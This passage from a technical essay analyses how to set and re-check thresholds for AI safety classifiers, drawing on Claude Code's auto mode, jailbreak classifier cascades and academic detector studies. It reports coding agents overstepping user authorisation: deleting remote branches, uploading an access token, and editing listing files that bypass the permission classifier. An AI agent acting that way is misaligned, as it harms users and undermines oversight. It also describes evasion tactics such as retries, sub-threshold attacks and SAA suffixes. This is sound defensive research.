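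Both methods rely on the TPR, which is dangerous if attackers are getting better at avoiding the detector. Suppose the TPR at B falls from 0.70 to 0.35 while the number of attacks stays at 100. The service then catches 35 attacks instead of 70, and the number getting through rises from 30 to 65. A team that still assumes a TPR of 0.70 would wrongly conclude that attacks had halved.

### Random audits

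Only an audit that ignores the scores can reveal such a change. The service picks requests at random, and people label them without seeing whether the detector flagged them. If the labels are correct, the share of attacks in this sample is an unbiased estimate of π, whatever the detector's error rates.

A random sample of 10,000 requests contains only one attack on average, and 37% of the time it contains none, so estimating the rate to within 40% takes about 240,000 requests. At a minute each, reading them would take one person 4,000 hours, or roughly two years of work. The labellers also have to be very accurate, because wrongly calling one benign request in 10,000 an attack would double the estimate.

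Reviewers can read far fewer requests if they sample more heavily from the higher scores and weight the results to correct for it. They could read all 1,070 flags at B and a tenth of the 9,000 or so requests between C and B. This works well for attacks that score as at least slightly suspicious, but it doesn't help with the 950,000 requests that score below D. If reviewers read 30,000 of those and find no attacks, the rule of three still gives an upper limit of 95 attacks a day among them, about as many as there are in all the higher bands together.

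A rough estimate of the attack rate may be enough, though. At a cost ratio of 1,000, C has the lowest expected cost for any attack rate between about 1 in 22,000 and 1 in 1,750, so estimating 243 attacks instead of 100, as in the flag-rate example, would not have changed the decision. At a ratio of 3,000, the same error would have changed it, because it raises L from 0.30 to 0.73 and makes D appear to have the lowest expected cost.

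### Attackers who try again

So far the attack rate has been uncertain but fixed. Attackers can also respond to the detector, most simply by trying again. If point C has an independent 90% chance of catching each attempt, the chance that at least one of ten attempts gets through is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. The chance is 97% at B and 26% at D. Real attempts are not independent. Sending the same text again usually gets the same score, so it is caught again, while an attacker who learns from each failure may succeed more often than these figures.

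Retries can change which threshold is best. Suppose the service's 100 daily attacks come from ten people who each try ten times, and that one success does all the harm a person intends. The cost ratio is now the cost of one person succeeding divided by the cost of one false block. The number of people who succeed each day is 10 at A, 9.7 at B, 6.5 at C and 2.6 at D. A and B cause false blocks while stopping almost nobody, so neither is cheapest at any cost ratio. Having no detector is cheapest up to a ratio of about 2,900, C from there to about 10,300, D from there to about 360,000, and blocking everything above that.

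If attackers keep trying until they get through, the threshold even determines the attack rate. Each needs 1/(1 − TPR) attempts on average, which is about 3 at B, 10 at C and 33 at D. Ten such attackers a day would make about 33 attempts at B and 333 at D. All ten would succeed either way, but a team that looked only at recall would see an improvement from 70% to 97%. The detector helps against such attackers only if the extra attempts use up their money or other resources, or give the service time to notice them.

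One response is to suspend an account after several flags. If the limit is three flags at point C, an attacker gets something through before being suspended only 27% of the time, assuming attempts are independent. But a benign account that sends five requests a day has about a 19% chance of reaching three flags within a month if old flags never expire. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* analyses how long to wait before acting on an alarm when few users are hackers. In its simulations, a fairly simple waiting rule did better than suspending users after a fixed number of alarms.

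### Attackers who choose how often to attack

An operator can use game theory to choose a threshold when the attack rate depends on that choice. Cárdenas and Baras (2006), in *Evaluation of Classifiers*, describe a simple case in which a detector catches 75% of attacks and flags half of all benign events. The operator wants to make as few errors as possible, counting missed attacks and false alarms equally. The attacker knows everything the operator knows, can choose any attack rate from 0 to 1, and wants the operator to make as many errors as possible.

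The operator's best strategy is to follow the detector four times in five and otherwise do nothing. The effective FPR is then 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, and the effective miss rate is 1 − 0.8 × 0.75, also 0.4. Because the two are equal, the operator is wrong 40% of the time whatever attack rate the attacker chooses. Always following the detector would be wrong 50% of the time if there were no attacks. (The graph that Cárdenas and Baras use to solve the game is, as they note, a cost curve.)

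This guarantee would be far too expensive for the invented service. At a cost ratio of 1,000, making the two errors equally costly would mean blocking about 97% of benign requests. This would protect the service against an attacker who could raise attacks to 3% of all traffic, 300 times the present rate, but an attacker with that ability has better options than driving up the operator's costs.

A more useful version limits what the attacker can change. *A Framework for the Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems*, by Cárdenas, Baras and Seamon, lets the evaluator set a range for the attack rate, a share β of otherwise detectable attacks that will evade the detector, and a share α of benign events that would otherwise raise no alarm but now will. The evaluator lowers the TPR to TPR × (1 − β), raises the FPR to α + FPR × (1 − α), and looks for the threshold with the lowest cost against the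 worst attacker within those limits. According to the paper, the worst attacker in most practical cases attacks at the highest rate in the range. In those cases the operator can minimise expected cost without game theory, using that rate and the adjusted TPR and FPR.

They tried this on data from the 1998 DARPA evaluation, with a simple detector that raised an alarm when a program ran with an unusually long input. Two weeks of data contained 81,108 program runs and 13 attacks. A missed attack cost 850 and a false alarm 100. A length limit of 399 caught all 13 attacks with about 23 false alarms, and a limit of 773 caught ten with no false alarms. The ordinary method gave a limit of 399, at an expected cost of 0.028 per run. On three other weeks of data, the cost was 0.069 per run, although attacks were less than half as common.

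With β at 10% and a tiny α, the pessimistic method chose the longer limit instead (the paper gives it as 799 in one place and 773 in another). The method's upper bound on the cost was 0.052, and the actual cost on the other three weeks was 0.027.

This is encouraging, but the choice was extremely close. The shorter limit caught three more attacks, worth 2,550, but added 23 false alarms, which cost 2,300. Reducing the benefit by 10% brings it to 2,295, just below the cost. If they had assumed that 9% of attacks would evade the detector, the method would have kept the limit of 399. The other three weeks came from the same simulation and preceded the first two, so they included no reaction from attackers. Cárdenas and colleagues acknowledge that intrusion tests contain too few attacks for reliable error bars, and that a threshold chosen for a worst case that never happens may be a poor one.

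The method is still a good check on a choice already made. Suppose the invented service faces three times as many attacks, and a tenth of the attacks it now catches evade it. At a cost ratio of 1,000, the daily cost is equivalent to about 67,000 false blocks at C, 88,000 at D and 112,000 at B. C still has the lowest cost, so the team need not worry about errors of that size.

### Keeping attackers unsure of the threshold

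Attackers may also choose how strong an attack to make. *Randomized Operating Point Selection in Adversarial Classification* (Lisý, Kessl and Pevný) uses the example of someone guessing passwords on a server. Guessing faster improves the chance of getting in but makes the attack easier to notice. If the threshold is fixed and the attacker knows it, the best attack is the strongest one that stays below it. If the defender switches between thresholds at random, that attack is sometimes caught, and a weaker one may serve the attacker better.

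In the model by Lisý and colleagues, the defender loses from false positives and missed attacks, and loses more when a missed attack is stronger. The attacker gains more from a stronger attack but is penalized if caught. Half of the attackers weigh this trade-off and respond to the defender, while the other half attack as they always did. Lisý and colleagues solved the game in two forms. In the first, both sides choose at the same time. In the second, the defender announces how often it will use each threshold, and the attacker then picks the best response. The second form is more realistic when attackers can study a copy of the detector.

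They computed the results for dozens of ROC curves from a real network intrusion detector, with assumed costs. Across 34 of these curves, randomising the threshold reduced the defender's cost by an average of 9% in the first form of the game and 15% in the second, compared with the best single threshold. In the two cases they show in detail, accounting for strategic attackers made little difference when the defender used only one threshold, so almost all the savings came from randomising. Randomising between two thresholds was enough to achieve a large part of those savings.

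The result also means that the earlier rule against using a threshold below the convex hull holds only if attackers don't react. An attacker who reacts has reason to attack just below a fixed threshold. If the defender instead mixes the thresholds on either side, the attacker has reason to attack just below one of those two, which may do more or less damage. Lisý and colleagues therefore kept the parts of their ROC curves that lie below the hull.

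These savings depend on assumptions that may not hold for a chatbot. One is that a less conspicuous attack does less harm. This is plausible for password guessing, where attackers avoid notice by guessing more slowly, but a prompt injection with a low score can do as much damage as one with a high score. The costs also differed from those of a consumer service. In the password example, the announced strategy used a threshold with an FPR of almost 0.8 13.5% of the time, which alone would wrongly flag about a tenth of benign items.

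The penalty for being caught matters most. In the model, an attacker who is caught loses something and can't try again. Someone who can retry without penalty will eventually face the loosest threshold, as with the random mixture of B and C. When Lisý and colleagues raised the penalty in a game with two thresholds, the defender's costs fell and it needed the stricter threshold less often. With a penalty equal to half the reward for the strongest possible attack, the attacker stopped attacking if the defender used the strictest threshold often enough. A service that can raise this penalty, for example by suspending accounts that are hard to replace, may therefore gain more from doing so than from moving its threshold.

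## Adding a second check instead of moving one threshold

Besides letting an item through or blocking it, the system can check it again before deciding. A slower, better classifier or a human reviewer could do the check, or the system could text a customer to confirm a payment. Each check takes time and money, so it makes sense only when it is uncertain enough whether the item is an attack.

### Which items to check

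Suppose a check costs R and always gives the right answer. For an item with probability p of being an attack, the average costs are

allow = p × C_miss  check = R  block = (1 − p) × C_block

Checking has a lower expected cost than allowing when p is above R/C_miss, and a lower expected cost than blocking when p is below 1 − R/C_block. The items to check are those with p between these two values.

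In the payments example, a false block costs $0.50 and a missed attack costs $500. If confirming a payment takes the customer a minute, worth $0.25, then R is 0.5 in units where C_block is 1 and C_miss is 1,000. The service should let through payments with a probability of attack below 0.05%, check those between 0.05% and 50%, and block those above 50%. Without the check, it would block everything above about 0.1%.

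The range disappears when R reaches C_miss × C_block / (C_miss + C_block), which is just under C_block if missed attacks cost much more than false blocks. The $5 human review in the section on costs costs ten times as much as a $0.50 false block, so sending an item to that reviewer before deciding would never be worth it.

Real checks make mistakes. If a check catches a share t of the attacks it sees and wrongly blocks a share f of the benign items, the average cost of checking an item is

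R + p × (1 − t) × C_miss + (1 − p) × f × C_block

Comparing this with the other two options gives new limits:

lower limit = (R + f × C_block) / (t × C_miss + f × C_block)

upper limit = [(1 − f) × C_block − R] / [(1 − f) × C_block + (1 − t) × C_miss]

With t at 0.90, f at 0.05 and the same costs as before, the range is 0.06% to 0.45%. The lower limit hardly changes, but the upper limit falls from 50% to 0.45%. The check would clear one attack in ten, so above that limit, blocking an item outright has a lower expected cost than checking it.

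The next table applies these rules to the invented detector's score bands. With threshold C and no check, the daily cost is 19,999.

| Score band | Share that are attacks | Perfect check, R = 0.5 | Perfect check, R = 0.1 | Imperfect check, R = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and above | 29% | check | check | block |
| B up to A | 3.2% | check | check | block |
| C up to B | 0.22% | check | check | check |
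| D up to C | 0.017% | allow | check | allow |
| below D | 0.0003% | allow | allow | allow |
| Daily cost | | 15,045 | 8,009 | 17,960 |

A cheap, reliable check makes it worthwhile to flag more items. At R = 0.1, the service should check every item above threshold D, which was far too loose for blocking. The imperfect check helps only if the service uses it sparingly. Sending it every item above C would cost about 24,500 a day, more than having no check.

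Both t and f should come from tests on the items that the service would send to the second check. A check that does well on traffic overall may do worse on the ambiguous items.

### The two stages of auto mode

Claude Code's auto mode, as Anthropic described it in March 2026, has a second check built into its classifier. Stage 1 outputs yes or no without reasoning and is instructed to err on the side of blocking. Actions it clears go ahead, while flagged actions go to stage 2, which receives the same input with an instruction to reason carefully and makes the final decision. Stage 2 can reuse most of stage 1's computation because only the last instruction differs.

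| | False positives, 10,000 real actions | Misses, 52 overeager actions | Misses, 1,000 synthetic data leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage 1 alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

Of every 10,000 benign actions, stage 1 flags 850 and stage 2 clears 810 of those. Stage 2 also clears about 11% of the overeager actions that reach it, so it is much like the imperfect check above.

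Whether stage 2 is worth having depends on the cost ratio and on how common dangerous actions are. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, then in a million actions stage 2 prevents about 80,900 false blocks and lets through 104 more dangerous actions, or one for every 780 false blocks prevented. If a missed dangerous action costs more than about 780 false blocks, blocking everything that stage 1 flags costs less. The break-even ratio is about 78 if one action in 100 is dangerous, and 7,800 if one in 10,000 is. Anthropic publishes neither a rate of dangerous actions nor a cost ratio, so these break-even ratios are calculated from its error rates and assumed rates of dangerous actions.

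These figures are also rough, because the extra misses amount to only five or six of the 52 overeager actions. If there were five, the 95% Wilson interval for their share is 4% to 21%, which puts the break-even ratio between about 390 and 1,900 when one action in 1,000 is dangerous. For the synthetic data leaks, stage 2 adds fewer misses and the ratio is about 2,100.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. A user who says "clean up the PR", for example, hasn't agreed to a forced overwrite of the shared history. This may be part of why the classifier misses more when it reasons carefully than when it gives a quick yes or no, since reasoning gives it more opportunity to find something that looks like permission. Anthropic tried changing the instructions, but every change it tried did more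 harm than good.

### When a false block costs only a retry

A false block in auto mode usually leads only to a retry, because the agent is told why it was blocked and finds another way to do the job. If a retry uses $0.02 of computing, 780 false blocks cost about $16. Stage 2 would then be worthwhile only if the average missed action did less than $16 of damage. In Anthropic's incident log, one agent deleted remote branches and another uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal cluster. Mistakes like these could easily cost more than $16. If a false block instead ended the session and cost the user $10, the break-even point would be $7,800 of damage per missed action.

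This is a weaker argument for dropping stage 2 than it seems, because retries become more expensive as false blocks accumulate. After three denials in a row or 20 in a session, auto mode stops the agent and asks the user what to do, or ends the process if there is no user to ask. With stage 1 alone, an agent would reach 20 false blocks after about 235 benign actions on average, compared with about 5,000 with both stages. If each interruption costs $5 of someone's time, that adds $0.25 to the cost of each of the 20 false blocks that led to it, and the break-even damage rises from $16 to about $210. The limit of three in a row would make interruptions even more frequent, especially if the agent's next attempt resembles the one just blocked.

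### Comparison with human approvers

The older alternative to auto mode is to use the user as the second check, by asking them before each action. In August 2026 Anthropic published a comparison of the two. It had hired 1,053 testers for what they thought was a coding study, and once in each session it replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 143 of these commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053, or 89%. The testers caught about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate didn't change.

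Anthropic has an obvious interest in this result. The testers were also not working on their own code, so they had less to lose, although they knew they were being evaluated. But the gap is probably too large for these problems to explain all of it.

The experiment measured only the catch rate, so someone who refused every prompt would have scored 100%. In ordinary use, Claude Code's users reject 3% of permission prompts, which gives a rough idea of the human FPR. If most of the rejected actions were harmless, people wrongly block up to 3% of benign actions, compared with 0.4% for auto mode in March. Auto mode would then have both a higher catch rate and a lower FPR than people. However, the two human rates come from different groups of people, and users sometimes reject a harmless command because they have changed their minds.

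Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence because users chose their own mode and may have chosen manual approval for riskier work.

### A test on ambiguous requests

Willison (2026), a software developer, responded to the August announcement by asking for more independent confirmation of its prompt-injection results. An independent test of overeager actions already existed, and auto mode had done much worse in it. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 requests such as "cancel my stale job for ticket 4812". The test environments also contained similarly named targets that the agent was supposed to leave alone, and fixed rules determined which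 targets each request covered. The agent attempted 253 actions that would change something, and 142 of them went beyond what the user had authorised.

| Actions | Number | Miss rate | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 253 | 81.0% | 19.8% |
| Seen by the classifier | 160 | 70.3% | 31.9% |
| File edits, not seen by the classifier | 93 | 100% | 0% |

Across all actions, auto mode blocked 19.0% of the unauthorised ones and 19.8% of the authorised ones, which is no better than random guessing. The result was similar for only the actions that the classifier saw, at 29.7% and 31.9%. Auto mode did better when the task was to cancel jobs, blocking 47% of unauthorised actions and 10.5% of authorised ones.

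No threshold can catch the file edits, because they bypass the classifier and never get a score. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for deleting something, it often edited the file that listed the stored items instead. These edits accounted for 49 of the 78 misses on tasks that involved deleting stored files.

Ji and colleagues warn against comparing their miss rates with Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side. They tested one agent model on artificial tasks, with one run per request. A language model judged whether each action was authorised, and it agreed with a human on 44 of the 50 actions checked. Changing the six disputed labels would barely affect the result, but the judge could have made similar mistakes on the other 203 actions.

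Even so, the test identifies a real weakness. To guard against manipulation, the classifier reads only the user's messages and the agent's actions, not what the agent's tools return. It therefore often lacks the information to determine who owns a job, and rereading the same input in stage 2 doesn't help. By August Anthropic had given it some of the missing information, such as whether a repository is public and whether a command would discard unsaved work. Adding information this way seems more promising than moving a threshold.

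### Constitutional Classifiers++

Anthropic's jailbreak classifiers use a second stage mainly to save compute. If the first stage uses c₁ compute per item, the second uses c₂, and the first passes a share e of the traffic to the second, the average compute per item is c₁ + e × c₂.

Cunningham and colleagues first built a cascade from two language models, the smaller of which used about a third as much compute as the larger. They set the larger model's threshold so that, used alone, it would flag 0.1% of WildChat conversations. They set the smaller model's threshold loosely enough to flag the vast majority of their known attacks, which meant passing about 10% of traffic to the larger model. On average, the cascade therefore used about 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times the compute of running the larger model on everything. Because the smaller model accounted for 77% of that compute, passing on less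 traffic would have saved little, and they needed a lighter first stage to save much more.

Their production system uses a probe, which adds almost no computation because it reads signals the protected model has already computed. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier. The final score is a weighted average, with 0.55 of the weight on the probe and 0.45 on the classifier, whereas in auto mode the second stage simply overrules the first.

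| System | Relative computing cost | Refusals, production traffic | Serious jailbreaks found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
| One large classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| Cascade of two language models | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Production system with probe | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

The cascade of language models used 5.4 times less compute than the single large classifier, partly because its models were newer and more efficient. The production system used about eight times less compute than the cascade, or about 40 times less than the single classifier.

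Cunningham and colleagues measured the production system's 0.05% refusal rate over one month starting in December 2025, in a shadow deployment that ran on live traffic without blocking anything. They compare it with the 0.38% rate of Sharma and colleagues' original system. Their table also gives 0.073% for the previous generation, so the production system's rate is about a third lower than that version's. The single classifier and the first cascade both refused less traffic than the production system. All of these rates count correct refusals together with false ones.

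The cascade of language models had almost the same rate of serious jailbreaks as the single classifier, so there is no sign that the small first stage let more attacks through. But the gain in security is much less well established than the reduction in computing, because the jailbreak counts are tiny. At the previous generation's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced 3.7 serious jailbreaks, and a count of one is statistically compatible with a true average as high as 5.6.

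### Google's two thresholds

Google's cascade for detecting cyberattack requests, described by Kramár and colleagues, follows the three-way rule. It lets a request through if the probe's score is below a lower threshold, flags it if the score is above an upper one, and sends it to Gemini 2.5 Flash for a second check if the score is in between.

To choose the two thresholds, they start by sending every request to Flash. They then hand requests back to the probe from both ends of the score range, letting through those with the lowest scores and flagging those with the highest. At each step, they hand over requests from whichever end adds less error per Flash call saved. They can treat the two ends separately because letting through a low-scoring request doesn't affect the error from flagging a high-scoring one.

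The best version of the cascade sent about 8% of requests to Flash, although an appendix gives the figure as about 3%. With the error weights from the section on costs, the cascade had a lower test error than either the probe alone (2.64%) or Flash alone (2.04%). Sending a larger share of requests to Flash increased the error, as the formula for an imperfect check predicts, because a check that makes mistakes can overturn good decisions.

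Kramár and colleagues also report that a cascade could do better than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. That cascade probably sent fewer than 8% of requests to Flash, since sending 8% would cost roughly a twelfth as much as sending all of them.

The savings are convincing because the probe uses so little compute, but the gain in accuracy is doubtful. The error bars are wide, and Kramár and colleagues say they overlap for most of the versions plotted. They also drew the curve by trying different thresholds on the test data, which probably makes the cascade look slightly better than it is. They don't consider this a problem because they varied only one parameter.

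### Checks that miss the same attacks

A second check that runs only on flagged items can remove false blocks, but it can't catch attacks that the first stage let through. If the hypothetical service checks only items that score above C, it still misses the ten attacks a day that score below C, however accurate the check is.

A second detector catches more attacks only if it checks requests that the first one cleared and misses different attacks. Suppose the service adds a detector that, like point C, misses 10% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of benign requests, and the service blocks anything that either detector flags. If the two detectors make independent errors on benign requests, false blocks roughly double, to about 19,900 a day. The table shows the daily cost at a cost ratio of 3,000.

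| Of the ten attacks C misses, the new detector also misses | Attacks missed | Daily cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (independent errors) | 1 | 22,900 |
| 5 | 5 | 34,900 |
| 9 | 9 | 46,900 |
| No second detector | 10 | 40,000 |

The new detector has the same error rates in the first three rows, but in the third it costs more than it saves.

In Anthropic's experiment with human testers, auto mode allowed 116 of the dangerous commands, and the testers had refused only six of those, or 5%. If the errors had been independent, the testers would have refused about 16. Having them review everything that auto mode allowed would have reduced the miss rate only from 11.0% to 10.4%.

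Detectors that work in different ways are more likely to miss different attacks. Cunningham and colleagues compared how their classifiers ranked about 7,000 jailbreak attempts. The rankings of the probe and a language-model classifier agreed less than those of two language-model classifiers. Averaging the scores of the probe and one language-model classifier also stopped more attacks than averaging the scores of the two language models, and used less compute. The researchers chose the weights for each average using the same attacks they tested it on, but equal weights did almost as well for the pair with the probe.

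A team considering a second detector should measure how many of the first detector's misses the second one catches. The second detector's overall true positive rate can be misleading, because it may come mostly from attacks that the first detector already stops. Measuring this takes a lot of data. If the first detector misses 10% of attacks, a test set needs 1,000 attacks to provide 100 misses.

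## Setting the threshold on live traffic and re-checking it

A threshold is a number on a detector's score scale, and the FPR it produces depends on who is sending the requests. If a service's users write longer or odder prompts than those in the test set, benign scores may run higher, and the threshold that gave point B an FPR of 0.1% in testing may give 0.3% in use. So before anything gets blocked, the team should set the number again on the service's own traffic:

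1. Take a random sample of recent requests, score them, and remove any real attacks found among the highest scores.
2. Put the threshold at the score that a share α of the sample reaches or exceeds, where α is the FPR of the chosen operating point. This score is the (1 − α) quantile.
3. Run the detector on live traffic in shadow mode, which means that it logs what it would have flagged but blocks nothing.
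4. Read flags from a later period than the sample, and calculate the realised FPR from the benign ones.
5. Recalculate the expected cost with that FPR and with the TPR on the test attacks at the new threshold. Start blocking if the result is still acceptable.

The last step is easy to forget. If the threshold had to go up to keep the FPR at 0.1%, recall has fallen, and a different operating point may now have a lower expected cost.

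### How far a quantile can miss

For point B, a team with 10,000 benign requests would set the threshold at the tenth-highest score, which would be different in another sample of 10,000. If the items are independent and no scores are tied, the true FPR of a threshold at the k-th highest of n scores follows a beta distribution with parameters k and n + 1 − k. Its mean is α = k/(n + 1) and its variance is α(1 − α)/(n + 2). *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives this result for the share of items that are not flagged. When α is small, the standard deviation is roughly α/√k, so the precision of the threshold depends on how many benign items score above it.

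| Target FPR | Benign items | Items at or above the threshold | Realised FPR, 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 200 | 10 | 2.4% to 8.4% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 10 | 0.5% to 1.7% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1 | 0.003% to 0.37% |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 10 | 0.05% to 0.17% |
| 0.1% | 100,000 | 100 | 0.08% to 0.12% |

*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) advises that 1,000 items are enough for most purposes. That is reasonable for a target of 10%, where the standard deviation is just under one percentage point, but with a target of 0.1%, a single odd request among the 1,000 would set the threshold.

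This is why a team with an FPR limit should aim below it, as in the earlier example of four false positives in 10,000. In the simulations in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)* (2016), a threshold whose measured FPR just met the limit failed to keep the true FPR within it. *A flexible model-free prediction-based framework for feature ranking* (2019) gives the minimum number of benign items needed to choose a threshold safely as log δ / log(1 − α), where α is the FPR limit and δ is the accepted chance of exceeding it. For a limit of 0.1% and a δ of 5%, the minimum is 2,995, in line with the rule of three. With only that many items, the threshold has to be above every benign score in the sample.

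*Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (2022) points out that measuring the realised FPR adds its own error. If 10,000 items are used to set the threshold and 10,000 fresh ones to check it, each step has a relative error of about 32% at an FPR of 0.1%, and the two errors combine to about 45%. But one day of live traffic at point B produces about 1,000 false positives, enough to measure that day's FPR to within about 6%.

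All these figures assume that items are independent. If one customer's script sends the same harmless request 500 times, those copies can determine the threshold for everyone, so it is better to limit how many requests each account contributes.

*Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) re-tests prompt-injection detectors for agents. It sets its thresholds for a 1% false-positive rate on the same benign items it uses for testing, and acknowledges that this favours the detectors. One of its benign sets has 585 tool outputs, so the threshold is determined by about six of them, the highest-scoring ones.

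### Curated prompts and real users

A bigger sample doesn't help if it comes from the wrong traffic. Tehabsim and colleagues tested how much this matters for four jailbreak detectors that use a model's internal signals. MTK tracks a prompt's position relative to known benign and malicious prompts, layer by layer. GradSafe compares gradients, HiddenDetect uses hidden states, and the fourth is a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's activations. For comparison, they added windowed perplexity, which flags text to which a language model assigns a low probability. They tested all five on four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (Llama-2, Llama-3, Mistral and Vicuna) against twelve families of jailbreak.

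They first set each threshold to give a 5% FPR on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. They then measured the FPR on 500 real user prompts from the ToxicChat dataset.

| Detector | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 23.6% | 11.6% | 27.2% | 25.2% |
| Linear probe | 19.8% | 12.4% | 16.6% | 16.4% |
| GradSafe | 7.8% | 11.0% | 30.4% | 26.0% |
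| HiddenDetect | 7.8% | 6.8% | 2.6% | 9.8% |
| Windowed perplexity | 16.2% | 12.2% | 13.8% | 17.4% |

Because each threshold was set on 200 prompts, some of these FPRs could miss 5% by chance. Tehabsim and colleagues estimate that chance could explain an FPR of up to about 9%, and most of the results are above that even after correcting for multiple comparisons. They also set MTK's threshold on equally small samples of ToxicChat, and the FPR was lower than with Dolly, so the small sample isn't the explanation. Dolly prompts score lower than what people type into chatbots. On WildChat, a second set of real conversations, the Dolly thresholds gave an FPR above 5% in 19 of 20 cases.

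Resetting the thresholds on about 1,000 real prompts brought MTK's FPR back to between 3.2% and 5.4%, but its average recall over the twelve families dropped from 0.965 to 0.570 on Llama-2. GradSafe's average recall dropped from 0.754 to 0.350 on Mistral. Much of the recall under the curated thresholds had come from flagging a fifth or a quarter of all prompts.

MTK almost never caught some attack families, which the averages don't show. One is SAA, which wraps a harmful request in a template and adds a suffix found by automated search. On Llama-3, MTK's AUROC for SAA was 0.918, but its recall was 0.002. On Llama-2, its AUROC for requests translated into Zulu was 0.902, and its recall was 0.034. AUROC can be high when recall is near zero. For example, if every attack scored higher than exactly 92% of benign prompts, the AUROC would be 0.92 and recall at an FPR of 5% would be zero.

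When attack scores are bunched together like this, a small change in the threshold can change recall sharply. For SAA on Llama-2, recall went from 0.114 to 1.000 as the FPR moved from 5.4% to 7.6%, a difference of 11 flagged prompts among the 500 benign ones. A threshold set on 200 prompts could land on either side of that jump by chance. At a cost ratio of 1,000, the invented service would benefit from the extra 2.2 points of FPR if SAA made up more than about a quarter of its attacks, but a team with a fixed FPR budget of 5% would never consider the higher rate.

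At an FPR budget of 1%, the linear probe on Llama-3 had the highest average recall over the twelve families of any detector that reads internal signals, 0.416. MTK had the highest average AUROC on Llama-3, 0.962, but its recall was 0.174. For the invented service, at a cost ratio of 1,000, a detector saves about TPR − 10 × FPR of the cost of having none. If the families were equally common, the probe would save 32% at an FPR of 1%. MTK on Llama-2 would save 3% at its 5% setting and would cost more than it saved at its 1% setting.

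Windowed perplexity, the crudest of the five methods, caught every SAA prompt on three of the four models at the 1% setting, though it did poorly on most fluent attacks. This supports adding a second detector with different weaknesses.

Tehabsim and colleagues also changed MTK's reference data, the known prompts it compares new ones with. On Llama-3, replacing 200 of the malicious references with SAA-like ones raised recall on SAA from 0.002 to 1.000 but lowered average recall on the other eleven families from 0.785 to 0.727. On Mistral, the replacement lowered recall on SAA and cut average recall on the others from 0.472 to 0.095. They reset the threshold each time, so checking only the FPR budget would not have revealed these drops in recall.

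The models in this study are old and small, and two of the detectors are partly adaptations of the published versions, so the exact figures probably won't carry over to a current commercial system. ToxicChat and WildChat are also stand-ins for a particular service's traffic. The attacks were published ones that nobody adapted to the detectors, and an attacker who did adapt them would presumably lower recall further. But the central result depends little on these details. Benign prompts from different sources get different scores, so a threshold set at a quantile of one sample's scores reflects the peculiarities of that sample.

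A threshold can also refuse less live traffic than intended. Cunningham and colleagues set the threshold of their single large classifier to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations, but it refused only 0.038% of production traffic. It therefore made fewer false blocks than they had allowed for and probably missed more attacks than necessary.

### Shadow mode

Commercial filters now have settings for testing a policy on live traffic. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces new capabilities to safely build generative AI applications* (2025) announced a "detect mode" for Amazon's AI filters, which reports what a policy would catch without acting on it. AWS recommends testing rules for its older web firewall in a staging environment, then in "count mode" on production traffic, before switching them on.

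Shadow mode is good at finding a single harmless pattern that triggers the detector repeatedly. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes a monitor for a working agent system, with one rule that flags repeated boilerplate as a sign of fabricated content. On its first production run, the rule fired on a star-rating field that about ten legitimate sources shared, and it would have done so every day. The developers fixed the problem within hours, and the monitor then raised no alarms for 26 days. The deployment was small, and its offline test had only four harmless cases. No one noticed the star-rating problem in any of them.

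Real attacks among the shadow flags inflate the measured FPR, just as mislabelled attacks do in a test set. At point C the effect is negligible, so there is no need to read the 10,000 flags a day, but at point A someone has to read all 140 to exclude the real attacks from the count.

Once blocking starts, users rephrase blocked requests, agents look for another route, and attackers begin to probe, and a test without blocking can't show any of this. AWS also warns that count mode, which records matches without blocking, usually produces more matches than enforcement, because a rule that blocks a request stops later rules from evaluating it.

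On the invented service at a cost ratio of 1,000, each day in shadow mode also adds the equivalent of about 80,000 false blocks to the expected cost, compared with enforcing point C. A day or two produces plenty of false positives to count, but a longer run also covers the different traffic that weekends, month ends and new customers bring. A sensible compromise is to enforce point A immediately, which blocks about 100 benign requests a day, while C runs in shadow mode.

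Once blocking begins, AWS advises setting an alarm for unexpected rises in blocked requests, keeping a quick way to switch back to count mode, and monitoring closely for at least two weeks.

### Why the flag rate is not enough

The flag rate is the easiest number to watch, but the same shift in it can come from changes that call for opposite responses. The table shows the invented service at point B.

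| Change | Flags a day | Real attacks among them | Share real | Attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,070 | 70 | 6.5% | 30 |
| Benign drift: FPR rises to 0.15% | 1,570 | 70 | 4.5% | 30 |
| More attacks: 800 a day | 1,559 | 560 | 36% | 240 |
| Better evasion: TPR falls to 0.35 | 1,035 | 35 | 3.4% | 65 |
| Twice the attacks and better evasion | 1,070 | 70 | 6.5% | 130 |

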